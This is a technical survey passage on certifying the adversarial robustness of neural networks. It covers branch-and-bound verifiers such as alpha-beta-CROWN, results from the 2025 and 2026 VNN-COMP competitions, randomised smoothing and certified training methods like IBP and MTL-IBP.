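The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The network's smallest output is 1, for instance at (1, 0). But any convex shape containing (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the sum is 0. So even a verifier that uses the tightest convex shape around the whole first layer's outputs cannot prove a lower bound above 0. If the property required an output above 0.5, the proof would fail even though the property is true.

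Multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 turns the error of 1 into an error of 1,000, so the error has no upper limit. The error can remain even if a verifier encloses several layers together, say 90% of the network's layers at a time, because adding enough layers that merely copy their inputs will separate the two parts of the example. Only enclosing all the layers at once is always exact, and that is as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues proved similar results for smooth functions such as tanh, and a proof assistant has checked their theorems.

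These worst cases rule out a convex relaxation that is exact for every network, however much computation it uses, but they do not show how large the error is on trained networks. To settle every question, a verifier must therefore also split the region into smaller cases, as branch and bound does. In the example, splitting on the signs of the first layer's two ReLU inputs separates the lines from the triangle and removes the point (1, 1).

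Tighter relaxations can reduce the number of cases. Mao and colleagues proved that, with the worst order of splitting, enclosing whole layers never requires more cases than a single-neuron relaxation. In one example they constructed, it requires exponentially fewer than DeepPoly. But on an ordinary network each case would take longer to bound, so fewer cases do not by themselves make the verifier faster.

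## How large a network can be certified today, and by what means?

Verifiers can now settle many robustness questions about image classifiers with several million parameters (weights and biases), but they still time out on a large share of the hard ones. The best verifiers combine linear relaxations like those in the previous section with branch and bound, which splits an undecided question into smaller cases. For much larger networks, the main option is randomised smoothing, which gives a probabilistic guarantee about a modified classifier.

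### Branch and bound

Branch and bound repeats a few steps:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole region, using a fast relaxation. If the bound is positive, the network is robust there.
2. If it is not, split the question into two cases that together cover the region.
3. Bound the margin in each case. Set aside every case with a positive bound and split the others again.
4. Stop when no cases are left, which proves robustness, or when a case yields a real adversarial example.

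A verifier can split on an unstable ReLU or cut the range of an input in two. Either way, the smallest of the final bounds is a proved lower bound for the whole region.

For a worked example, take the one-input network from the discussion of PGD and make its dip half as deep:

m(x) = 1 − 15·ReLU(x − 0.25) + 30·ReLU(x − 0.30) − 15·ReLU(x − 0.35), for x between −1 and 1.

The true minimum is 0.25, at x = 0.30, so the network is robust. Interval arithmetic cannot prove it. The three ReLU outputs reach at most 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, and none falls below 0, so the lower bound is

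1 − 15 × 0.75 + 30 × 0 − 15 × 0.65 = −20.

The first and third outputs are largest at x = 1, but there the second output is 0.70, not 0.

Splitting at 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 makes every ReLU stable, so the margin is affine on each piece:

| Piece | Margin | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 to 0.30 | 4.75 − 15x | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.35 | 15x − 4.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four minima are positive, which proves robustness, and the smallest equals the true minimum. The verifier has to add up the terms in x before it bounds them, because interval arithmetic on the separate terms would still give a lower bound of −18.5 on the last piece, where the margin is always 1.

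A tighter relaxation needs fewer splits. With the triangle relaxation, the bound on the whole region is −12.65. Splitting at 0.25 proves the left side and raises the bound on the right side to −0.4. A second split, at 0.30, gives a bound of 0.25 on both remaining pieces. The proof then takes three cases instead of four, even though the third ReLU is still unstable in one of them.

Branch and bound can also disprove robustness. With the original, deeper dip, the minimum between 0.25 and 0.30 would be −0.5, at x = 0.30. That is a real input, so the verifier would find an adversarial example that PGD usually misses.

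In this example, splitting on a ReLU and splitting the input have the same effect, but with many inputs they differ greatly. Halving the range of each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels once would create 2^784 boxes. Splitting the input therefore suits networks with few inputs, such as the five of ACAS Xu, while verifiers for image classifiers mostly split on ReLUs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a simple rule of splitting the input box along its longest side.

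Splitting on ReLUs always terminates, for the same reason as in Reluplex, but splitting the input may go on forever if the smallest margin is exactly zero.

### Choosing the next split

The order of the splits strongly affects the running time. A poor early split produces two cases that are almost as hard as the original problem, and the verifier then repeats much of the same work in both.

A common rule for choosing which ReLU to split, filtered smart branching, shortlists a few ReLUs with a quick estimate, then tries each split and recomputes the bounds. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the trial to two levels of splits, but only near the start of the search. In one version, a split that fixes *a* more ReLUs in one case and *b* more in the other scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). Balanced splits score higher because the verifier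 has to finish both cases. Fixing five ReLUs in each case scores 2.3, while fixing nine in one and one in the other scores 0.8.

Davis and colleagues report that lookahead solved up to 57% more questions. That figure comes from one benchmark, on which Marabou, a verifier that runs on ordinary processors, went from solving 30 of 235 questions to solving 47. Marabou's results on MNIST networks changed much less. With α,β-CROWN, a faster verifier, lookahead settled only two more questions across six benchmarks, though it shortened the average time on questions that needed branch and bound by roughly 15% to 24%. Lookahead also takes time to run. It increased the time for one easy question from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds but reduced the time for a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds.

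Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, save time by computing the bound less often. The bound usually rises with each split until it becomes positive, so their verifier makes several splits at once before computing it. If the bound is then positive, the verifier searches back for the point where it changed sign, because unnecessary splits would create extra cases. On 500 questions about MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this reduced the average time by 17% to 30%.

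These savings are useful, but they only slightly increase the size of network that can be verified. In the worst case, one more unstable ReLU doubles the work, which a 30% saving does not offset.

### Mixed-integer programming

Tjeng and colleagues left the splitting to a general-purpose solver. They described the network as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. An unstable ReLU with input h between l and u and output r gets an extra variable z, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

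r ≥ 0, r ≥ h, r ≤ uz and r ≤ h − l(1 − z).

If z = 1, the constraints force r = h and h ≥ 0, so the ReLU is active. If z = 0, they force r = 0 and h ≤ 0.

The solver first lets z take any value from 0 to 1, which gives the triangle relaxation. For example, when l = −1, u = 2 and h = 0.5, setting z = 0.5 allows r = 1, although the actual output is 0.5. The solver then splits the problem into two cases, z = 0 and z = 1, so it is also doing branch and bound.

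The bounds l and u appear in the constraints, so tighter bounds give the solver a better starting point. They also leave fewer ReLUs unstable. RefineZono computes these bounds with zonotopes before calling its exact solver.

### How α,β-CROWN works

α,β-CROWN has become the strongest general verifier by making each case cheap to bound. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, reproduce its developers' description. It builds on CROWN, whose calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound many cases at once.

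The α stands for the slopes of CROWN's lower lines. α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound, and it can stop at any time because every slope from 0 to 1 is sound. In the one-input example, only the second ReLU needs a lower line, since the other two have negative weights. A slope of 0 gives a bound of −20, and a slope of 1 gives −38. The best slope, 0.35, gives −12.65, which matches the triangle relaxation's bound without solving a linear program.

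The β stands for multipliers that bring the split constraints into the bound. Suppose the margin in one case is m = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The case covers only inputs where h = x₁ + x₂ is at least 0. Ignoring that condition gives a lower bound of −1.5. But for any β ≥ 0, m − βh is at most m wherever h ≥ 0, so a lower bound on m − βh is also a lower bound on m in this case. With β = 1, m − βh is always 0.5, which proves the case. The verifier tunes β by gradient ascent too.

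α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that hold for every remaining adversarial example but exclude some of the impossible points in the relaxation. It can derive them from cases it has already settled. If it has proved that there is no adversarial example with ReLUs 1 and 2 both active, it can add z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 to the other cases. This excludes fractional values such as z₁ = z₂ = 0.8, which the relaxation would otherwise allow.

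For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can instead pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver, much as RefineZono does. In Davis and colleagues' experiments, it ran an attack first, then tried a single bound on the whole region, and started branch and bound only if both failed.

### The 2025 competition

Researchers compare verifiers every year at VNN-COMP, an international competition that began in 2020. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. On each benchmark, which is a set of related questions, the best verifier receives a score of 100 and the others receive proportional scores.

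Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for seven verifiers on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The table covers the regular ones:

| Verifier | Score | Questions settled | Wrong answers, strict check | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
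| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

NeuralSAT combines bounds on the network with techniques from logic solvers. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, so methods descended from AI2 are still competitive when they add splitting and run on fast hardware.

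The organisers made two counts of wrong answers because rounding errors can decide whether a borderline counterexample is valid. The second count accepts counterexamples that miss by up to a millionth. The wrong answers include missing or invalid counterexamples, so not all of them are false proofs.

SobolBox's errors illustrate the difference between testing and proof. It samples many inputs, searches around the extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound. SobolBox reported 1,122 properties as true under the strict check, more than PyRAT, but only 740 of those answers remained under the more tolerant check.

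The organisers usually don't know the right answers. If two verifiers disagree, the one reporting a violation has to supply a counterexample, but an error that every verifier makes causes no disagreement and could go unnoticed. Two benchmarks address this. SoundnessBench contains adversarial examples that its designers hid from attacks such as PGD. SAT ReLU turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, by the kind of construction used to prove that verification is NP-complete.

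The ranking may also favour α,β-CROWN somewhat. Its team proposed or helped propose seven of the benchmarks, including CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and many teams tune their verifiers for the competition. NeuralSAT came second without such tuning.

### The 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN won again in Lisbon in July 2026, but by a small margin over a newcomer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 verifiers and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 questions. The top four were:

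| Verifier | Score | Questions settled | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |

Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines zonotopes, linear relaxations, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. Vibecheck had no recorded errors, which is encouraging but does not prove that its code is sound. Agate had 955 wrong answers because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

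α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the questions, but this overstates what it can do with large image classifiers. Almost a third of the questions came from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons.

The competition also included a deliberately basic verifier, SuperSimple, which runs PGD, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimised slopes, and never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, so a basic attack was enough to find most of them. It found only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, because most of the proofs required more than a single pass of bounds. Some of the difference between the two verifiers comes from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

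### Image classifiers that still time out

Two of the competition's benchmarks use harder image classifiers. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and TinyImageNet has 64 × 64 photographs in 200. Davis and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on both outside the competition, with a powerful GPU and a limit of six minutes per question. With lookahead, it settled 112 of 200 questions on CIFAR-100 and 130 of 200 on TinyImageNet. These shares would be higher for ordinary test images, because the benchmarks' designers had removed images that plain CROWN could prove robust.

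Published sizes for these networks differ. Ladner and colleagues list 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, while Davis and colleagues give 14.4 to 31.6 million for the CIFAR and TinyImageNet networks they tested. The larger figures may be more accurate, because one of the CIFAR-100 networks is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard design with about 11 million parameters.

Even networks with certified training can be too hard. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

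| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

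The timeouts make it impossible to say which of the first two networks is more robust. If every undecided image is robust, the true robust accuracy is 72.62% for the standard network and 74.61% for the wide one. The wide network could therefore be more robust, despite its much lower certified accuracy. Its 1,433 timeouts used more than 16 days of computing time.

### ImageNet, transformers and language models

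The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Its benchmark had only 18 questions, and some of them let an attacker change just one pixel. Proving robustness to a one-pixel change is far easier than proving it for the full ℓ∞ ball, because most of the early neurons don't change.

The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to certify. Some of the competition's other networks had 67 or 68 million parameters but only two to five inputs that could vary. The number of unstable ReLUs matters more, and it depends on the input region and on how the network was trained.

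Transformers, the design behind modern language models, are harder to certify for a different reason. Their attention layers multiply computed values together and apply a softmax, so the network is not affine even after fixing the state of every ReLU. A verifier can still split the range of a value and bound each part, but no finite list of cases makes the answer exact.

The competition's main transformer benchmark uses two tiny CIFAR-10 classifiers, with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and a perturbation radius of 1/255. Its designers shrank the networks and replaced one kind of normalisation to make verification feasible. The classifiers label only about 60% of clean images correctly. Even these small networks were difficult to verify reliably in 2024, when, according to Brix and colleagues, the solver behind Marabou reported that no counterexample existed in cases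 where the team expected one.

Verifying the sentence classifiers in the competition does not certify a language model either. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that takes this list as input. The benchmark's designers generated variations of a sentence, such as misspellings and paraphrases, and drew a box around their lists. A proof covers every list in that box, but the list for another paraphrase could fall outside it.

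None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe includes a generative language model. They cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper from the NeuralSAT team that works towards an abstract domain for large GPT models. Language models with billions of parameters are more than ten thousand times larger than the competition's small transformers, and the competition results give no evidence that exact methods are close to certifying models of that size.

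### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works on larger networks because it uses only their outputs. It turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which many times adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel of the image, and returns the class that f outputs most often.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image without changing g's answer. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that f chooses the top class under noise, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other class. If p_A is greater than p_B, the answer stays the same within an ℓ2 distance of

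R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. A verifier can always use p_B = 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The simpler formula comes from considering the worst possible f. Suppose the attacker moves the image by a distance d. Among all classifiers that choose the top class with probability p_A at the original image, the one that loses the most has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. The original image then lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from that boundary. After the move, the probability of the top class is

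Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ),

where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other f does at least as well, however many layers it has.

Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-50, a 50-layer network for ImageNet, and certified 49% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. AI2 and the exact verifiers described above have no comparable result on ordinary networks of that size.

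The guarantee is weaker, however, because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed a 0.1% chance that the certificate would be wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if f gives all 100,000 the same label, the method can certify only about 3.8σ.

The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier g, not to f, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy g, which runs the network many times for each answer. The network must classify noisy images well, which usually requires special training. More noise allows larger certified radii, but it hides details and lowers accuracy on clean images.

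An ℓ2 certificate covers only a small ℓ∞ ball when images are large. If each of d inputs changes by ε, the ℓ2 distance is ε√d. An ImageNet image usually has 150,528 inputs, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5/388, or about 0.0013. This is about a third of 1/255, the smallest step by which a pixel in an ordinary image file can change.

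## Can a network be trained to be certifiable, and what does that cost?

The verifiers described so far work on networks that are already trained. Certified training optimizes a verifier's bound during training. These networks are much easier to verify than PGD-trained ones, but they make more mistakes on ordinary images. Much of the research since 2018 has focused on reducing this gap in accuracy.

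### Training on a proved bound

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, who had all worked on AI2, introduced DiffAI in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (2018). They argued that heuristic defences are not enough where safety is at stake. PGD training uses the loss at one perturbed image, whereas DiffAI uses the highest loss anywhere in the shape that the abstract run produces:

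minimise over θ: E [ max ℓ(z, L) over all z in γ(T#_N(α(R(x)))) ].

Here z is a vector of scores. The shape contains every output the network can produce on the region, so this maximum is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, whereas PGD gives a lower bound.

Training also requires computing how the maximum changes with each weight. DiffAI therefore builds its abstract transformers from operations such as addition, multiplication and ReLU, so the software that computes gradients for ordinary training can also compute them for the abstract run.

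Wong and Kolter (2018) developed a similar loss in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They used the dual of the triangle relaxation to compute a bound without solving a linear program, in a pass much like the backward pass of ordinary training. For a convolutional MNIST classifier, they proved that the error rate stays below 5.8% under any perturbation up to ε = 0.1.

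DiffAI worked on larger networks, including the MNIST network with 88,500 hidden units. DeepZ proved nearly all the properties for that network at ε = 0.1, but larger radii were harder.

A low loss in certified training proves something about the training images only, so a verifier still has to check each new image.

### Interval bound propagation

Gowal and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation*, showed that boxes alone are enough to train good certifiable networks. Their method, IBP, stores a box as a centre c and a radius r for each value, instead of a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

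c = (l + u)/2 and r = (u − l)/2.

An affine layer turns these into

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. To see why, suppose each input differs from its centre by dⱼ, which is at most rⱼ in size. Output i then differs from its centre by the sum of Wᵢⱼdⱼ. That sum is largest when every dⱼ has its full size and the same sign as its weight, which gives the sum of |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ. The bias moves the centre but does not change the radius.

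A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it to the two ends of the interval, c′ − r′ and c′ + r′, and computes a new centre and radius from the results.

At the last layer, IBP subtracts the scores before bounding them. If w_j and b_j are the weights and bias for class j, the lowest lead that the box allows the correct class L over class j is

d_j = (w_L − w_j)·c + b_L − b_j − |w_L − w_j|·r.

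These worst-case leads go into the cross-entropy loss:

ℓ_IBP = ln(1 + the sum of exp(−d_j) over all j other than L).

The real leads are at least d_j, so the real loss is at most ℓ_IBP. Like any proved upper bound on the loss, ℓ_IBP proves robustness when it is below ln 2 (about 0.69).

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and ε = 0.1. Its hidden neurons compute r₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and r₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The scores are s_A = r₁ + 2r₂ and s_B = 3r₁ + r₂, and the correct class is A.

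1. The hidden centres are 0.1 and 0.9, and both radii are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.
2. The first interval, [−0.1, 0.3], becomes [0, 0.3] after the ReLU, with centre and radius 0.15. The second, [0.7, 1.1], does not change.
3. A leads by r₂ − 2r₁. The centre of this lead is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and its radius is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so d_B = 0.1.
4. The loss is ln(1 + exp(−0.1)), or about 0.644, which is low enough to prove robustness.

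The true minimum lead is 0.3, at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3. IBP's bound is lower because it combines the largest r₁ with the smallest r₂, and no input produces both. Bounding the two scores separately would give an even lower bound of −0.6.

The formula for the radius also suggests why certified training reduces accuracy. If a neuron has 100 inputs with the same radius and weights of ±0.1, its output has ten times that radius. After two such layers, the radius is 100 times as large. Training can limit this growth by shrinking the weights or by making neurons inactive throughout the region, since an inactive neuron's output has radius zero. Both make it harder for the network to tell images apart.

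The bounds are extremely loose at the start of training, so Gowal and colleagues gradually raised ε from zero and shifted from the ordinary loss to ℓ_IBP. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, this took hundreds of passes through the data. Later researchers shortened training with initial weights that slow the growth of the boxes, and with batch normalisation, which reduces an imbalance between active and inactive neurons.

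IBP was fast enough for a version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 photographs in 1,000 classes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) lists Gowal and colleagues' result at ε = 1/255 as 15.96% accuracy on clean images and 6.13% certified accuracy.

### Why the loosest bound often trains best

Training with IBP has usually produced better networks than training with tighter relaxations, even though a tighter relaxation is closer to the true worst-case loss and one would expect it to be a better training target. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work by Jovanović and others, which attributes the paradox to discontinuities and to training losses that are harder to minimise.

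DeepPoly can make the loss discontinuous in the weights. Suppose a ReLU's input h ranges from −1 to u, and the correct class leads by r + 0.5, where r is the ReLU's output. DeepPoly chooses the lower line that gives the relaxation the smaller area, which is r ≥ 0 if u is below 1 and r ≥ h if u is above 1. At u = 0.99 the lower bound on the lead is 0.5. At u = 1.01 it is −0.5, because h can be −1. A tiny change in the weights that moves u past 1 thus raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.97, and the gradient before the jump does not reflect it. With a box, the lower bound on r is 0 in both cases, so the loss does not change.

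Tighter bounds can also be very sensitive to the weights even where they are continuous. DeepZ gives an unstable ReLU with input bounds l and u the slope u/(u − l), so an input range of −0.1 to 0.1 gives a slope of 0.5. Raising the neuron's bias by 0.05 changes the slope to 0.75, which affects every later bound that depends on the neuron. A gradient computed before such a change therefore soon becomes inaccurate.

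Training can also make boxes much tighter than they are on an ordinary network, because their looseness depends on how the network computes its function. The branch-and-bound example earlier used a margin that equals 1 except for a dip to 0.25 at x = 0.30. It combined three ReLUs in a single hidden layer, and interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −20. Another network computes exactly the same margin with a second hidden layer:

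m(x) = 1 − 0.75·ReLU(1 − 20·ReLU(x − 0.30) − 20·ReLU(0.30 − x)).

For x between −1 and 1, the two inner ReLUs lie in [0, 0.7] and [0, 1.3], so the input of the outer ReLU lies in [−39, 1]. Its output lies in [0, 1], and the margin lies in [0.25, 1]. The lower bound is now exact. Melis and colleagues cite evidence that IBP training also brings the propagated box closer to the smallest box around the real outputs, while training with other relaxations does not.

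Researchers have tried to get the benefits of tighter bounds without these problems. Gaussian loss smoothing, one attempt De Palma cites, averages the loss over small random changes to the weights. In the DeepPoly example, the average would rise gradually as u approaches 1, so the gradient could reflect the coming increase. CROWN-IBP, an older compromise, uses boxes for the hidden layers and CROWN only for the final bound, and often shifts to pure IBP during training.

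Tuning may partly explain the paradox. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* searched for better training settings for CROWN-IBP and plain IBP. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP then reached 60.94% certified accuracy and plain IBP 55.99%, and the best settings it found for CROWN-IBP kept more weight on the tighter bound. At ε = 8/255, they put almost no weight on that bound, and plain IBP was slightly ahead.

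### Mixing attacks with bounds

PGD underestimates the worst-case loss and IBP overestimates it, often by a wide margin. The most successful recent methods aim for an estimate in between. COLT, an early example, runs attacks within the shapes that bound the values at the network's intermediate layers, instead of on the image. TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest, so the two errors partly cancel.

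SABR still uses IBP, but on a smaller box. It first runs PGD to find an adversarial example, then places the small box near that example, wholly inside the original region. For example, a pixel might start at 0.5, with ε = 0.1, and PGD might move it to 0.6. If the small box has a tenth of the full radius, SABR centres it at 0.59, so it covers 0.58 to 0.60 instead of 0.4 to 0.6.

MTL-IBP simply mixes the two losses:

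(1 − α)·ℓ_PGD + α·ℓ_IBP.

CC-IBP takes a weighted average of the worst leads found by PGD and IBP, then computes the loss from that average. In the two-input example, PGD would find a worst lead of 0.3 and IBP would give 0.1. With α = 0.5, CC-IBP uses a lead of 0.2 and gets a loss of 0.598, while MTL-IBP computes a loss for each lead and averages the two losses to get 0.599. The methods differ more when the IBP bound is very loose.

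Raising α from 0 to 1 moves either loss continuously from adversarial training to IBP. De Palma and earlier co-authors called losses with this property expressive. The best settings depend strongly on the radius. For CIFAR-10, De Palma's MTL-IBP networks used α = 0.004 at ε = 2/255 and α = 0.5 at ε = 8/255. SABR's small box had 1% of the full radius at ε = 2/255 and 70% at ε = 8/255. Even a weight of 0.004 can matter a great deal, since an IBP loss of 500 would add 2 to the total.

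The true worst-case loss can be higher than any of these mixed losses, so none of them is a proved bound. The certificates still hold, because a sound verifier checks the finished network and does not use the training loss.

However, the finished network needs a better verifier. At ε = 2/255, one pass of CROWN certified 51.35% of CIFAR-10 test images for a published MTL-IBP network, while a complete verifier certified 63.24%. At 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%. De Palma estimates that checking the whole CIFAR-10 test set for one recent network takes about 30 hours at 2/255 and three hours at 8/255. Training that network takes about four and a half hours, compared with 37 minutes for PGD training of a network with the same design.

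### Learning from an adversarially trained network

Two methods from 2026 train a certifiable network by knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the internal values or output probabilities of a teacher, in this case a PGD-trained network. Defensive distillation used the same technique to hide gradients, but in these methods a verifier checks the student.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the values that enter the last layer of each network, using the teacher's values for the clean image as the target. For the student, it mixes the values at an adversarial example with the IBP interval, then penalises the largest squared distance between the target and any point in the mixed interval. If the teacher's value is 1.0 and the student's mixed interval is [0.4, 1.3], the penalty is 0.36, the squared distance from 1.0 to 0.4. CC-Dist adds these penalties to the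 CC-IBP loss.

Over six training runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, CC-Dist raised average clean accuracy from CC-IBP's 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At ε = 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about one point and certified accuracy hardly changed. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose by 2.55 points and certified accuracy by 1.16. A teacher with a different design had higher clean accuracy on TinyImageNet and resisted PGD better, but the student learned less from it.

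Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, uses the teacher's output probabilities instead. It replaces the PGD loss in MTL-IBP with a measure of how far the student's probabilities on an adversarial example differ from the teacher's probabilities on the clean image. This may help because it gives the student a finite target. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and a rival 0.1, the student's score for the correct class should ideally lead the rival's by ln 8, or about 2.08. Ordinary cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so it pushes the lead up without limit. Larger leads tend to require larger weights, which also widen IBP's boxes.

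### Current results

The table gives the accuracy on clean images followed by the certified accuracy, in percent. The first four rows come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, which gives two tuned settings for each method; the table uses the one with the higher certified accuracy. De Palma and Melis and colleagues report the results in the other rows.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
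|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retuned | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR, retuned | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
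| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

Unlike an ordinary ReLU network, SortNet is designed so that no score can change by more than the largest change to any input. Within an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the correct class's score can therefore fall by at most ε, and a rival's can rise by at most ε. A single run proves robustness if the correct class leads every other class by more than 2ε. SortNet does best at the larger radius on CIFAR-10, where it certifies more images than any of the ReLU networks in the table.

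The table omits some recent networks, including one prepared for the 2026 competition, described in the previous section, that was better than every row on both measures at 2/255. The figures at 8/255 are much further from those for heuristic defences, whose empirical robust accuracy has reached at least 71.1% with a much larger network.

### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Every method in the table can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing one network per method can be misleading. If one network has 80% clean and 63% certified accuracy and another has 78% and 64%, neither is better on both. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* argues that researchers should compare Pareto fronts. A method's Pareto front is the set of its results for which none of its other results is better on one accuracy without being worse on the other.

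The paper used an automatic search of 300 trials per method and benchmark to choose settings such as the learning rate, the length of each training phase and the balance between losses. The search improved older methods a lot. At 2/255, it raised CROWN-IBP's best earlier result of 67.60% clean and 57.11% certified accuracy by almost nine and nearly four points respectively. On TinyImageNet, it raised MTL-IBP's best earlier certified accuracy from 27.73% to 30.67% and its clean accuracy from 35.97% to 39.75%. Some of the apparent progress of newer methods therefore reflected poor tuning of the older ones.

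Certified accuracy for ReLU networks at 8/255 has improved very little. Plain IBP, a method from 2018, reaches 35.35%, and AD-CERT reaches 35.84%. The newer methods mainly improve accuracy on clean images. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, retuned IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all reach about 94%, and the paper suggests they have reached a limit.

Many published figures, including certified accuracies, also overestimate performance on new images. Researchers commonly choose training settings by looking at test results, as the retuning study and De Palma both did to allow comparison with earlier work. When the retuning study chose settings on separate images, the results at 2/255 were worse along the entire front for every method. Choosing settings on test results does not invalidate the certificates for individual test images.

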